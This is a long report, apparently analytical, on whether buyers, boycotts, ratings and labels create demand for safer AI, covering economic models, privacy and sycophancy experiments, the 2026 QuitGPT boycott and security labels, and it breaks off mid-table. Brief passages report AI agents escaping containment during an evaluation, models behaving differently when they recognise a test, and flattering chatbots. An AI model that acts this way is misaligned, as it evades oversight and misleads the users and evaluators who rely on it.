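A safety rating shows buyers only what the test measures. In 2012 an American institute funded by insurers introduced a crash test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 models tested were rated acceptable or better, though many of the others had earned top marks in older tests. Ratings of AI products would have the same limitation.

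### What separated success from failure

The table compares the campaigns on conditions that might explain their results.

| Condition | Seat belts | Designated drivers | Smoking | Illegal drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple act to copy | Fasten the belt | Choose a sober driver before going out | Easy to describe, hard for addicts to do | Refuse an offer |
| Visible behaviour | To passengers and police | To friends | Often | Rarely |
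| Repeated exposure | Yearly campaigns | Four television seasons | Years of advertising | Weekly advertisements or lessons |
| Supporting rules | Fines and police checks | Drink-driving laws | Taxes and smoke-free places | Bans that are hard to enforce in private |
| Messenger | Police and advertisers | Television characters | Young people criticising tobacco companies | Police officers and government advertising |

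Exposure and rules were evidently not enough, because the anti-drug campaigns had both. Visibility may explain part of the difference. Police officers and passengers can see an unfastened seat belt, but hardly anyone sees a teenager refuse a drug. The evidence about messengers is weaker, because the "truth" campaign and the tobacco companies' advertisements also differed in content. The table covers too few cases to test these explanations.

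Some careful uses of AI are simple enough to copy. For example, "look up every case the chatbot cites" is nearly as clear as "fasten your belt". "Use AI responsibly" is vaguer, and so is "check important answers", which leaves users to decide which answers are important and how to check them.

Most careful use of AI is hard for other people to see. Colleagues can't tell, for example, whether someone checked a figure before pasting it into a report. Employers could make these checks visible by asking staff to attach the source they used, though this would work better for facts than for advice or judgement.

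A message is easier to repeat through a chatbot than it was on television, because a chatbot can show a reminder when someone needs it. But users can stop noticing a reminder that appears every time, and AI companies' advertising may drown out the message, as alcohol marketing seems to have done to campaigns about drinking.

Supporting rules exist in a few places. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts can enforce such rules because opposing lawyers look for false citations. Nobody monitors people who ask a chatbot about medicines at home, and most people would not want that, so safer products would help more there than fines.

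AI companies have the best access to users, but they also have an interest in getting people to use their products more. Unlike tobacco companies, though, they can also profit from making those products safer. Doctors, teachers and professional bodies may be more credible about the uses they know, if they keep up with the technology.

The largest difference from road safety is that advice about AI has to keep changing. Wearing a seat belt has been good advice for decades, but advice to spot AI-generated pictures by counting fingers went out of date as image generators improved. Anyone who still follows it may trust a fake because the hands look right. Wakefield and colleagues identify changing recommendations as an obstacle for campaigns on diet and exercise.

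A campaign can still work after its advice changes. Many parents once learned to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Campaigns then told them to put babies on their backs, and sudden infant deaths fell by well over half in the countries that tracked them. The new advice required only a single act, doctors repeated it, and most of the people who needed it were new parents with no old habit to break. AI users have old habits, and the advice may change several times while they are using the same product. Rules based on how much harm a mistake would do should last longer than rules based on what AI currently gets wrong. For example, "Keep a backup that the agent cannot reach" is good advice however reliable the agent becomes.

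## Whether buyers will choose and pay for safer AI

People need less advice about using AI safely if the products themselves are safe. Companies have a commercial reason to make them safe if buyers prefer safer products or will pay extra for them. Economic theory suggests this incentive will be too weak, because buyers often can't tell which products are safe and much of the harm from an unsafe product falls on other people.

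### Safety that buyers cannot see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Sellers know whether a car is sound but buyers do not, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars still for sale falls, and buyers offer even less.

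Something similar could happen with AI assistants. Suppose a careful company spends $16 a month per user on an assistant that is worth $20 to the user, while a careless company spends $8 on one that is worth $10. If half the assistants are of each kind and buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay at most $15, the average value. The careful company then loses at least $1 a month on every user, so it leaves the market or becomes less careful. Buyers would have paid $18 for its assistant if they could have identified it.

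An AI user may never learn that a company stored her conversations insecurely or skipped a safety test, whereas the buyer of a bad car finds out when it breaks down. Economists call products like AI credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after using them. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to privacy. Buyers who cannot identify the companies that protect their data cannot reward them, so companies have little market incentive to protect it.

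People may judge the aspects of an AI assistant they can't observe by those they can. In Zou's survey, 76 per cent of people who used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of those who knew of it but did not use it. That gap was 35 percentage points, and the gap for ChatGPT was 24. Use may build trust, or people may choose assistants they already trust. Either way, using an assistant shows people how helpful it is, but not how its maker handles their conversations.

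Akerlof's argument is weaker where buyers can see failures, so markets are more likely to neglect hidden failures than obvious ones. Users notice when a chatbot insults them, and large business customers can test a product or write security requirements into a contract. The argument is also weaker where companies have reputations to protect, and the leading AI companies hope to keep their customers for years, unlike someone selling a single car.

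### Harm that falls on other people

With a reliable label, buyers could identify safer products, but they would not necessarily pay to protect other people. Suppose a safety measure costs $5 per user. It prevents $2 of expected harm to that user and $20 to other people, for example by stopping her AI agent from exposing her contacts' private details. The measure is worth having because it prevents $22 of expected harm for $5, but a user who considers only herself will pay at most $2 for it, even if she understands exactly what it does.

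She would pay the full $5 if she counted each dollar of harm to others as at least 15 cents of harm to herself (2 + 0.15 × 20 = 5). A little concern for others could therefore be enough, but she would also have to know about the harm and believe that her purchase prevents it.

The same user might support a law that makes everyone buy the safer version. If the $20 of harm falls evenly on other users, each of them pays $5 under the law and avoids $22 of harm. Without the law, each is $3 better off choosing the cheaper version, whatever the others choose, so they all choose it and end up worse off than under the law. Refusing to pay for safety is therefore poor evidence that someone opposes safety rules.

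### A model of companies' incentives

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much companies would invest in safety if they cared only about profit. One provider supplies a language model to two or more competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. Each firm then negotiates a fee for the model, decides how much training to add, and chooses how much to sell.

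If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. A firm's cost per sale, before the provider's fee, is:

cost = a + b / (amount of safety training)^β

Here, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b reflects how much avoidable accidents cost the firm, and β is how quickly training reduces those accidents.

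Consumers in this model respond to prices but not directly to safety. Their concern about safety affects a firm only if accidents harm the firm, so the result depends on whether anyone notices the accidents. If β is 1 and the firms add to the provider's training, total training is proportional to the square root of b. If customers noticed only a quarter of the accidents, and a firm had only its reputation to lose, b would be a quarter as large. Total training would then halve, and avoidable accidents would be twice as common.

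A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. But with more rivals, each firm sells less and so gains less from reducing accidents. When products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is again 1, going from two firms to ten lowers each firm's target level of training by a third.

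The provider may invest too little in safety data because it receives only part of the benefit. With a flat subscription fee, a provider that receives half the gains might collect only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, if its data is only moderately useful for the firms' own tasks. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more data, but each bargains separately.

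In this model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in safety, and increases it if the standard is stricter than what companies would have done anyway. Very strict standards reduce profits, so firms might stop using AI or the provider might leave the market. Fines also encourage investment by making accidents more expensive. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on.

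These conclusions depend on Tsoy's assumptions. In an earlier model by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, weak safety regulation could make AI less safe. Tsoy attributes the different result to how that model represents costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, that firms are alike, that no firm can use AI to drive out its competitors, and that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. When firms use a free open model instead, total investment is generally lower because no provider's work benefits them all.

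The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it fits a chatbot that gives bad advice about bookings much better than an agent that helps someone attack a hospital. Its main measure of welfare also omits the direct harm to consumers from accidents, although an extension includes it. In the $5 example, a profit-seeking company would ignore the $20 of harm to others unless the law made it pay. Fines or damages averaging at least $3 per user would make the safety measure worthwhile for the company, since the user would already pay $2.

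### What people would pay for privacy

The AI choice and bidding experiments described here measure demand for privacy and answer quality, which are only part of safety. Zou's choice experiment with subscription plans estimated the value of avoiding sponsored content, human review and training, and compared tasks of different sensitivity. The table gives the monthly value of avoiding each practice.

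| Practice avoided | Average | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 | Little difference | Little difference |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The increase for sensitive tasks suggests that people considered what a plan would expose, rather than just picking whatever sounded best. People valued avoiding human review nearly four times as much as avoiding training on their data, though Zou notes that public debate concentrates on training. But more privacy does not always mean more safety. AI companies use human reviewers to investigate misuse, so a plan that promised no human review could also suit people who want to misuse AI.

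The dollar values are probably too high. Schmidt and Bijmolt's average correction for hypothetical payments would reduce the $11.20 to about $9, and the larger correction from the review of 50 papers to $3.50. Zou also excluded the choices in which people wanted neither plan, so the values describe trade-offs between plans, not how many people would subscribe. Participants gave price as the main reason for 38 per cent of their choices, more than any other feature.

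Erlei and colleagues ran a real-money experiment with 610 people on a simulated shopping site. Participants earned 20 coins for a standard basket of products and 35 for one that an AI personalised, with 50 coins worth $1. To get the personalised basket, they had to share three personal details with the AI. If these details leaked, a seller's algorithm would charge them 30 coins more later. A comparison group also shared details but faced a random surcharge of the same size instead of a leak.

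Participants then bid between 0 and 30 coins, against a random price, for a label guaranteeing no leak in a second round. Financially, the label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone could avoid the risk by taking the standard basket and earning 15 coins less. People who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had refused it bid 13.6.

Erlei and colleagues interpret the bids as strong demand for transparency about privacy. However, people in the comparison group bid about as much to avoid the surcharge, which suggests that many participants simply disliked an uncertain cost. The allowed range may also have influenced the bids, since unsure participants might well have bid near its midpoint of 15 coins.

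Participants' bids after they learned of a leak are better evidence that they valued privacy itself. They raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins (6 to 8 cents), while people who learned that they had to pay the surcharge hardly changed theirs. But participants knew the experiment's label was accurate, and people may pay less for a real-world label if they doubt its claims.

Uncertainty about leaks also made people less likely to use AI at all. When participants knew that the chance of a leak or surcharge was 30 per cent, about half of each group chose personalisation. When they knew only that it was between 10 and 50 per cent, 56 per cent of the comparison group chose it, compared with 42 per cent when a leak could expose information such as their attitude to risk, and 34 per cent when it could expose their age, gender and income range. If buyers react this way to real products, careful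 companies will lose customers who fear leaks that those companies would have prevented, so they have a reason to want credible labels.

Buyers have also paid for privacy with their own money. In a 2011 experiment by Janice Tsai and colleagues, online shoppers could see how well different websites protected their privacy, and some paid about 60 cents more on a $15 purchase to use a more protective one. This supports the view that clear information can create demand, but a loss of privacy would have harmed mainly the buyers themselves.

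### Whether people prefer a more flattering chatbot

Chatbots can also do harm by telling people what they want to hear. If users prefer this, companies have a reason to make their chatbots more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans, who each made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger. Before most of the decisions, participants talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. One version imitated an ordinary consumer chatbot, and another was also instructed to make participants feel confident about the choice they were leaning towards.

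After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later one. The researchers acted on one of these answers for a random 1 per cent of participants, so the question had small but real stakes. On average, participants wanted the same chatbot 65 per cent of the time. The more flattering version was 1.5 percentage points less popular, which could plausibly be chance. Participants also found it slightly less useful and enjoyable. The underlying model mattered more, with participants preferring GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by 5.6 points.

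The ordinary version was already quite flattering. About 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported what the participant was inclined to do, compared with 77 per cent for the more flattering version. The experiment therefore gives companies little reason to make chatbots more flattering, but it cannot show that people would choose a chatbot franker than the ordinary version, because it did not include one.

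The result may also depend on the topic. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts and found that people trusted flattering chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. Someone who has just argued with a friend probably has more reason to enjoy being agreed with than someone estimating a tax bill.

People's immediate reactions can also differ from what they want over time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after users complained that it flattered them too much. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A company that relies on ratings of single answers could therefore make a chatbot that people like at first but later find annoying or harmful.

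### What people do about privacy

People often share information with chatbots that they would not want others to see. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82 per cent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47 per cent had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35 per cent their finances. At least 29 per cent must therefore have discussed health with ChatGPT despite considering such conversations sensitive.

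Their concern may still have been sincere. People also tell doctors things they want to keep private, because the advice is worth the risk. The survey did not cover what participants had typed, and a general question about vitamins reveals much less than a diagnosis with a name attached.

Tran and colleagues also asked whether people would give a chatbot access to their personal data in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), the average answer was 25 for email, 27 for access to their devices and 37 for search history. Only chatbot history was acceptable on average, at 61.

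These refusals can be consistent with the $2.97 a month that people in Zou's experiment would pay to avoid training. Access to someone's email can expose far more than training on chatbot conversations, and people often demand more to give up privacy than they would pay to protect it. The subscription was also probably worth much less than $200 to many participants, as 72 per cent used free accounts. The trade was also hypothetical, and some might agree to share their email with a real AI agent that could deal with a full inbox.

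Small rewards can outweigh stated concerns about privacy. In a 2017 paper, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker showed that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were more willing to hand over their friends' email addresses when offered free pizza, whatever they had said about privacy. The loss of privacy fell on their friends rather than on the students themselves.

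Low spending on privacy doesn't prove that demand is low. Few people in Zou's survey had ever paid for better privacy, but several assistants let users turn off training on their data for free, and many people may not have known that paid options existed.

Companies may also get little credit for being trustworthy. Tran and colleagues showed each participant 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Participants rated the sharing about 4 points out of 100 less appropriate when nobody had told them about it than when someone had asked for their consent. But their ratings did not differ significantly by whether the recipient was a hospital, a university researcher or a large technology company. Participants may have paid little attention to the recipient, because each scenario varied seven details at once. In Zou's survey, however, users ranked some AI companies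 as more trustworthy than others.

Users can switch if they learn that another assistant is safer. Four in five people in that survey had tried a second assistant, and about 43 per cent used different assistants for different tasks. Some users moved from ChatGPT to Claude in 2026. But users still need a reason to switch, and safer data handling rarely improves the next answer they get.

### Severe and shared harms

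None of these experiments on AI asked people to pay for protection against severe harm, or against harm to strangers. A laboratory market that Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao described in 2015 comes closer to measuring whether people will pay to protect strangers. Buyers could choose a cheap product that took money from an uninvolved person or a more expensive one that did less harm. Many Swiss participants kept paying extra for the less harmful product, even when sellers competed harder on price. But buyers in the market showed less concern for others than people making a similar decision on their own.

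The experiment suggests that some people would pay to make AI safer for strangers. But the harm in the experiment was certain and had an obvious victim, whereas an AI user may not know whether a safety feature will ever protect anyone.

Protection against rare, severe harms is also hard to sell because few buyers benefit from it in any given year. Suppose a feature prevents a $50,000 loss that would otherwise hit one user in 10,000 each year. The feature is worth $5 a year on average, and more to someone whom such a loss would ruin. But 9,999 of the 10,000 users would see no benefit that year, and anyone who treats the risk as zero will pay nothing. Many American homeowners in flood-prone areas go without flood insurance, even though the government has long subsidised it.

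Even fines and damages deter companies less when the possible harm is very large, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. The owners of a $10 billion company would lose no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Rules that require precautions before a release do not depend on the company being able to pay afterwards.

Researchers could measure demand for protection against these harms by adding to Zou's design a small chance of severe loss to the user and a separate chance of harm to others. They could offer real subscriptions, so that participants spend real money. They could also ask the same people to vote on a rule that would make everyone buy the safer plan at the same price. If many people declined to buy the plan but voted for the rule, the problem would be that they were unwilling to pay unless others did too, not that they were indifferent to safety.

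## Boycotts, safety ratings and labels

In early 2026 many people left ChatGPT because of what OpenAI had done. The campaign against ChatGPT shows that users can react quickly to a company's conduct, although much of what they objected to was political.

### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contracts

The QuitGPT boycott of ChatGPT began before OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. The organisers asked people to cancel their subscriptions and use other chatbots.

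They had many grievances. Futurism reports that they objected to the immigration agency ICE using a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT and blamed the chatbot's flattery for mental-health crises. Ethical Consumer adds that Brockman had provided half the money for a $100 million fund that opposes state regulation of AI.

On 26 February Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it allow "any lawful use" of Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), ruled out mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values, and selecting and attacking targets without a human, for which he argued current AI is too unreliable. DW reports that the Pentagon denied any interest in mass surveillance. The next day the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors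 to stop working with the company.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two exclusions and adds a third, for high-stakes automated decisions. It argues that OpenAI can enforce them because the models run only in the cloud, under its own safety systems. But the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and barred the AI from directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy already required human control. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claimed protection against surveillance misleading at best, and The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof.

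On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their contract that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Singh, 2026, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*). The amendment is the best evidence that the backlash changed anything at OpenAI, though critics of the contract's wording may have influenced it more than departing customers did.

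### What the daily percentages hide

The most widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, while its downloads fell 13 per cent. Claude's US downloads rose 37 per cent on the Friday and another 51 per cent on the Saturday, when the app reached the top of Apple's US App Store.

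A 295 per cent rise means almost four times as many uninstalls, but Lee does not say how many there were. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday.

ChatGPT's 13 per cent fall in downloads on Saturday followed a 14 per cent rise on Friday, so it only returned them to about Thursday's level (1.14 × 0.87 ≈ 0.99). Claude's two increases together roughly doubled its downloads (1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07), but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If Claude's audience had grown by 10 per cent and all the new users had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.17 per cent of its audience.

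Lee compares the 295 per cent with an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous month. Uninstalls cannot have grown by 9 per cent every day, or they would have increased thirteenfold in 30 days. Averaging daily percentages exaggerates growth, because a rise from 100 to 150 counts as 50 per cent but the fall back to 100 counts as only 33 per cent. Uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days, which is a better comparison.

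The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily US users fell 13 per cent on the Saturday and 5 per cent on the Sunday, but were only 2 per cent below the previous week's figure. All these numbers are estimates, and another analytics firm, Appfigures, put Claude's increase that Saturday at 88 per cent, according to Singh.

### How much of Claude's gain lasted

Claude's lead in daily downloads lasted from 1 to 5 March. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of Sensor Tower's annual report, finds that ChatGPT led every day afterwards, but by much less than before. Uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, so the backlash continued after the first weekend's headlines.

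Many of Claude's new users seem to have stayed. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* reports that the share of Claude's American users who left fell rapidly after March. The table uses Sensor Tower's figures for monthly users of the three largest assistants across 25 countries.

| Assistant | Users, December 2025 | Users, May 2026 | Share, December 2025 | Share, May 2026 |
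|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.05 billion | 1.11 billion | 52.8 per cent | 46.4 per cent |
| Gemini | 533 million | 662 million | About 27 per cent (implied by the other figures) | 27.7 per cent |
| Claude | 60.2 million | 245 million | 3 per cent | 10.3 per cent |

ChatGPT was losing share long before the boycott. It had 65.3 per cent in December 2024 and lost about one percentage point a month during 2025. At that rate it would have reached 47.6 per cent by the end of May 2026, only 1.2 points above the actual figure. Gemini gained the most share in 2025, but in the first five months of 2026 Claude gained about seven points and Gemini about one.

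ChatGPT's share fell, but its number of users grew. Sensor Tower (2026) counts each assistant's unique users across its app and website, so someone who starts using Claude lowers ChatGPT's share even if they keep using ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early March, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, and 1.2 billion by September.

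QuitGPT's numbers are a poor measure of how many people left ChatGPT. Its claim of 2.5 million participants in March included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media. Its organisers later claimed 4.5 million participants and estimated in *Raving Against the Machine* that they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. At $20 a month each, 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, but nobody has independently verified the organisers' estimate of cancellations.

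### Politics, publicity or a better product

Publicity had already raised the Claude app's ranking before the Pentagon dispute. The app ranked 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January and, according to Fortune (2026), 42nd just before Anthropic released Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. By 22 February, four days before Anthropic's refusal, it was only a little over 20 places from the top. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (2026) credits the Super Bowl campaign with raising its downloads. However, the remaining places were probably the hardest to gain, since each place near the top of the chart requires many more downloads.

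Anthropic also spent almost 13 times as much on digital advertising in the US in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier, according to Huang's figures.

In Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*, Sensor Tower's Seema Shah attributes much of Claude's growth to professionals, researchers and software developers. Another Sensor Tower analyst, in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), credits better models as well as improved sentiment. Meanwhile, the share of users ChatGPT lost each month rose from 12.7 per cent in January to 14.5 per cent in April, as adverts arrived in the American version, according to Business Standard.

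Claude's share grew proportionally faster in India than in the United States, where it should have grown fastest if anger about the Pentagon deal had been the main cause. Between December and May, its share more than quadrupled in India, from 2.2 to 10 per cent, and nearly tripled in the United States, from 5 to almost 14 per cent. India also supplied 59 million of Claude's 185 million additional users. Indians may also have cared about the dispute, but better products and wider publicity seem likelier explanations for most of the growth there.

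The Pentagon deal was still probably the main cause of the sudden uninstalls, because a gradual improvement in Claude cannot explain why so many Americans deleted ChatGPT on one Saturday. Marketing and product quality probably explain more of Claude's growth over the following months.

### Whether this was demand for safety

Some of the people who left ChatGPT were asking for safer AI. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because they might fail and kill the wrong people, and QuitGPT had complained about harm to users' mental health. But Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that even after the Pentagon deal, people were citing Brockman's donation as a reason to leave. Someone who left because of the donation might have done so even if ChatGPT had been the safest assistant available.

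Others may have wanted to avoid military AI altogether, in which case Claude was a poor choice. Amodei's statement describes Claude as extensively deployed across the Department of War, and Futurism cites reports that the military used it to help select targets in Iran.

The episode therefore looks more like demand for acceptable corporate conduct than demand for safety. To measure how much safety contributed, researchers would have needed to ask a random sample of users why they left or stayed, preferably before they had heard the campaign's reasons. A company's refusal of a government contract was at least easy for users to understand, unlike the quality of its safety tests.

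The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 were a different test because they involved safety failures without the same partisan conflict. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another organisation. The usage data show no sign that users left in comparable numbers afterwards. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a record 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, out of 76 billion across six chatbots.

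This is only indirect evidence of indifference. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the incidents, and a monthly total could hide a brief drop or the loss of its most safety-conscious users. People may also have seen little connection between an internal evaluation and the chatbot on their phones. The 81 per cent share of sessions is consistent with the 46.4 per cent share of users, because the first measures how often people use an assistant and the second measures how many people use it.

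### Rating companies and products

Users comparing OpenAI and Anthropic in March had little information except the companies' own statements. An independent rating can help, because buyers can't see most of what makes an AI system safe.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. Outside experts grade companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's systems), governance and information sharing.

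Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind got a C, and the others got Ds or a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety.

An overall grade can hide a dangerous weakness. If a B is worth 3 points and an F is worth 0, a company that gets Bs in five areas and an F in the sixth averages 2.5, or roughly a C+. The index also grades companies rather than products, so a parent cannot use it to judge whether a particular chatbot is suitable for a twelve-year-old.

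Common Sense Media, an American non-profit best known for advising parents about films and games, rates AI products for children. Its criteria include safety, privacy, fairness and transparency, and its risk ratings run from minimal to unacceptable. Testers may pose as teenagers to see how a chatbot responds. In April 2025 it rated companion chatbots from Character.AI, Nomi and Replika an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Later that year it rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers high risk, because they appeared to be adult products with extra safeguards.

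Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. The rating may have contributed, but parents had sued the company and regulators were paying attention, so the rating's effect can't be isolated. There is no good evidence yet that either organisation's ratings change which assistants people choose, and someone downloading an app can easily miss a grade in a report.

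Safety ratings need to be independent as well as widely known. Common Sense Media has partnered with OpenAI since 2024, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for policies that many AI companies oppose. Neither fact makes their findings wrong, but publishing the test questions and results would let outsiders check for bias.

### Security labels

In October 2020, Singapore introduced a four-level cybersecurity label for connected devices, such as cameras and smart locks. A device at level 1 must meet basic requirements, such as having no universal default password and receiving software updates. Level 2 also requires the manufacturer to follow secure development practices. For level 3, an approved laboratory analyses the software, and for level 4, the laboratory also tries to break into the device.

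The scheme is voluntary for most devices but compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers. Several hundred products have received labels, and Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise them. These agreements give manufacturers more reason to have their products tested, because one assessment can help them sell in several countries.

The United States has had more trouble with its label. Its communications regulator approved a voluntary Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024, with a code that buyers can scan to learn details such as how long the manufacturer will supply security updates. UL Solutions, the company chosen to run the programme, withdrew in December 2025 after the regulator investigated its ties to China. No products carrying the mark were on sale by then.

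Experiments suggest that people would use such labels. In a 2020 study by Shane Johnson and colleagues, British participants chose between hypothetical devices and were willing to pay more for those with a security label. As with AI subscriptions, they might pay less in a real shop. The experiment also made the label hard to overlook.

Restaurant hygiene grades offer evidence from real purchases. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues found that a salmonella outbreak before the policy had distorted the comparison, and the apparent health benefit disappeared once they accounted for it. Labels can evidently change scores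 and sales without making people safer.

AI products are also harder to label than routers. A company can change the model behind a chatbot overnight, so a test result may no longer describe the product people are using. A useful AI label would name the tested version and lapse after a major change. It would also state which use it covers, since an assistant that is safe for planning a holiday may be unsafe for managing someone's bank account.

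### Gaming and false reassurance

Companies can improve a rating without improving the product. In April 2025 Meta entered a popular chatbot ranking with a version of its Llama 4 model that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released publicly. The ranking measured users' preferences, not safety, but a company could also submit a specially tuned version for a safety test.

Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to limit pollution during emissions tests and pollute more on the road. An AI model may behave differently during a test even if its developer didn't intend it to, because some models can recognise when researchers are testing them. Unannounced tests of the public product would make both deliberate cheating and unintended differences less likely, especially if testers kept changing the questions.

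A weak label can attract the companies that least deserve it. Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe's requirements were lenient, and dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. An AI company with a poor record could value a "responsible AI" badge more than a company that users already trust would.

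Even an accurate label can reassure people too much. Someone who sees a security label on an AI agent may stop checking its actions, although the label covers only how well the agent resists hackers. Researchers could test for this by planting errors in the agent's work and measuring whether people miss more of them when the agent carries the label. If they do, the label should state its limits more clearly or show the main remaining risk.

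### Organisations as buyers

Large organisations don't have to rely on labels. A hospital buying an AI system can test it on its own records, demand the results of security audits, and require the supplier to report failures. It can also insist on compensation if the system causes harm. Few individuals buying a $20 subscription could negotiate such terms.

By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on conversations from their business products, but people with consumer accounts have to change a setting to opt out. This suggests that AI companies respond to demand for privacy when buyers understand the issue and spend enough.

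Those buyers can still ask for the wrong evidence. Some require a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor checks that a company has processes for identifying and handling risks. The certificate does not show that a particular model gives safe answers, so a hospital that accepts it instead of running its own tests may learn little about the danger to patients. Smaller firms may have to rely on the certificate because they lack the staff to test a model or the bargaining power to change a contract.

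Governments can set conditions on many purchases at once. Rules issued in April 2025 required US federal agencies to test AI and assess its likely effects before using it for high-impact decisions, such as those affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies can waive some of these requirements. Federal purchasing could also help the Cyber Trust Mark, since an executive order calls for consumer devices sold to the government to carry it from January 2027. Manufacturers that add the mark for government sales might also use it on products they sell to other buyers.

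But a powerful customer can demand fewer safeguards as easily as more. The Pentagon used a contract worth up to $200 million to press Anthropic to remove two restrictions. It would take about 830,000 people paying $20 a month to spend that much in a year. The supply-chain designation also threatened Anthropic's sales to military contractors. Public purchasing will therefore probably make AI safer only if the government wants safer AI or the law limits what agencies can ask for.

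## From public concern to pressure on governments

Whether a government wants safer AI depends partly on what voters demand. By autumn 2026 most Americans wanted AI companies to be more careful, but Congress had done little to make them.

### What Americans told pollsters

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more feared that people would use AI to harm others. But very few wanted to stop AI development completely, and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

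The table gives the answers to four questions that asked respondents to choose. One comes from a December 2025 Fox News poll, and another from an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answers |
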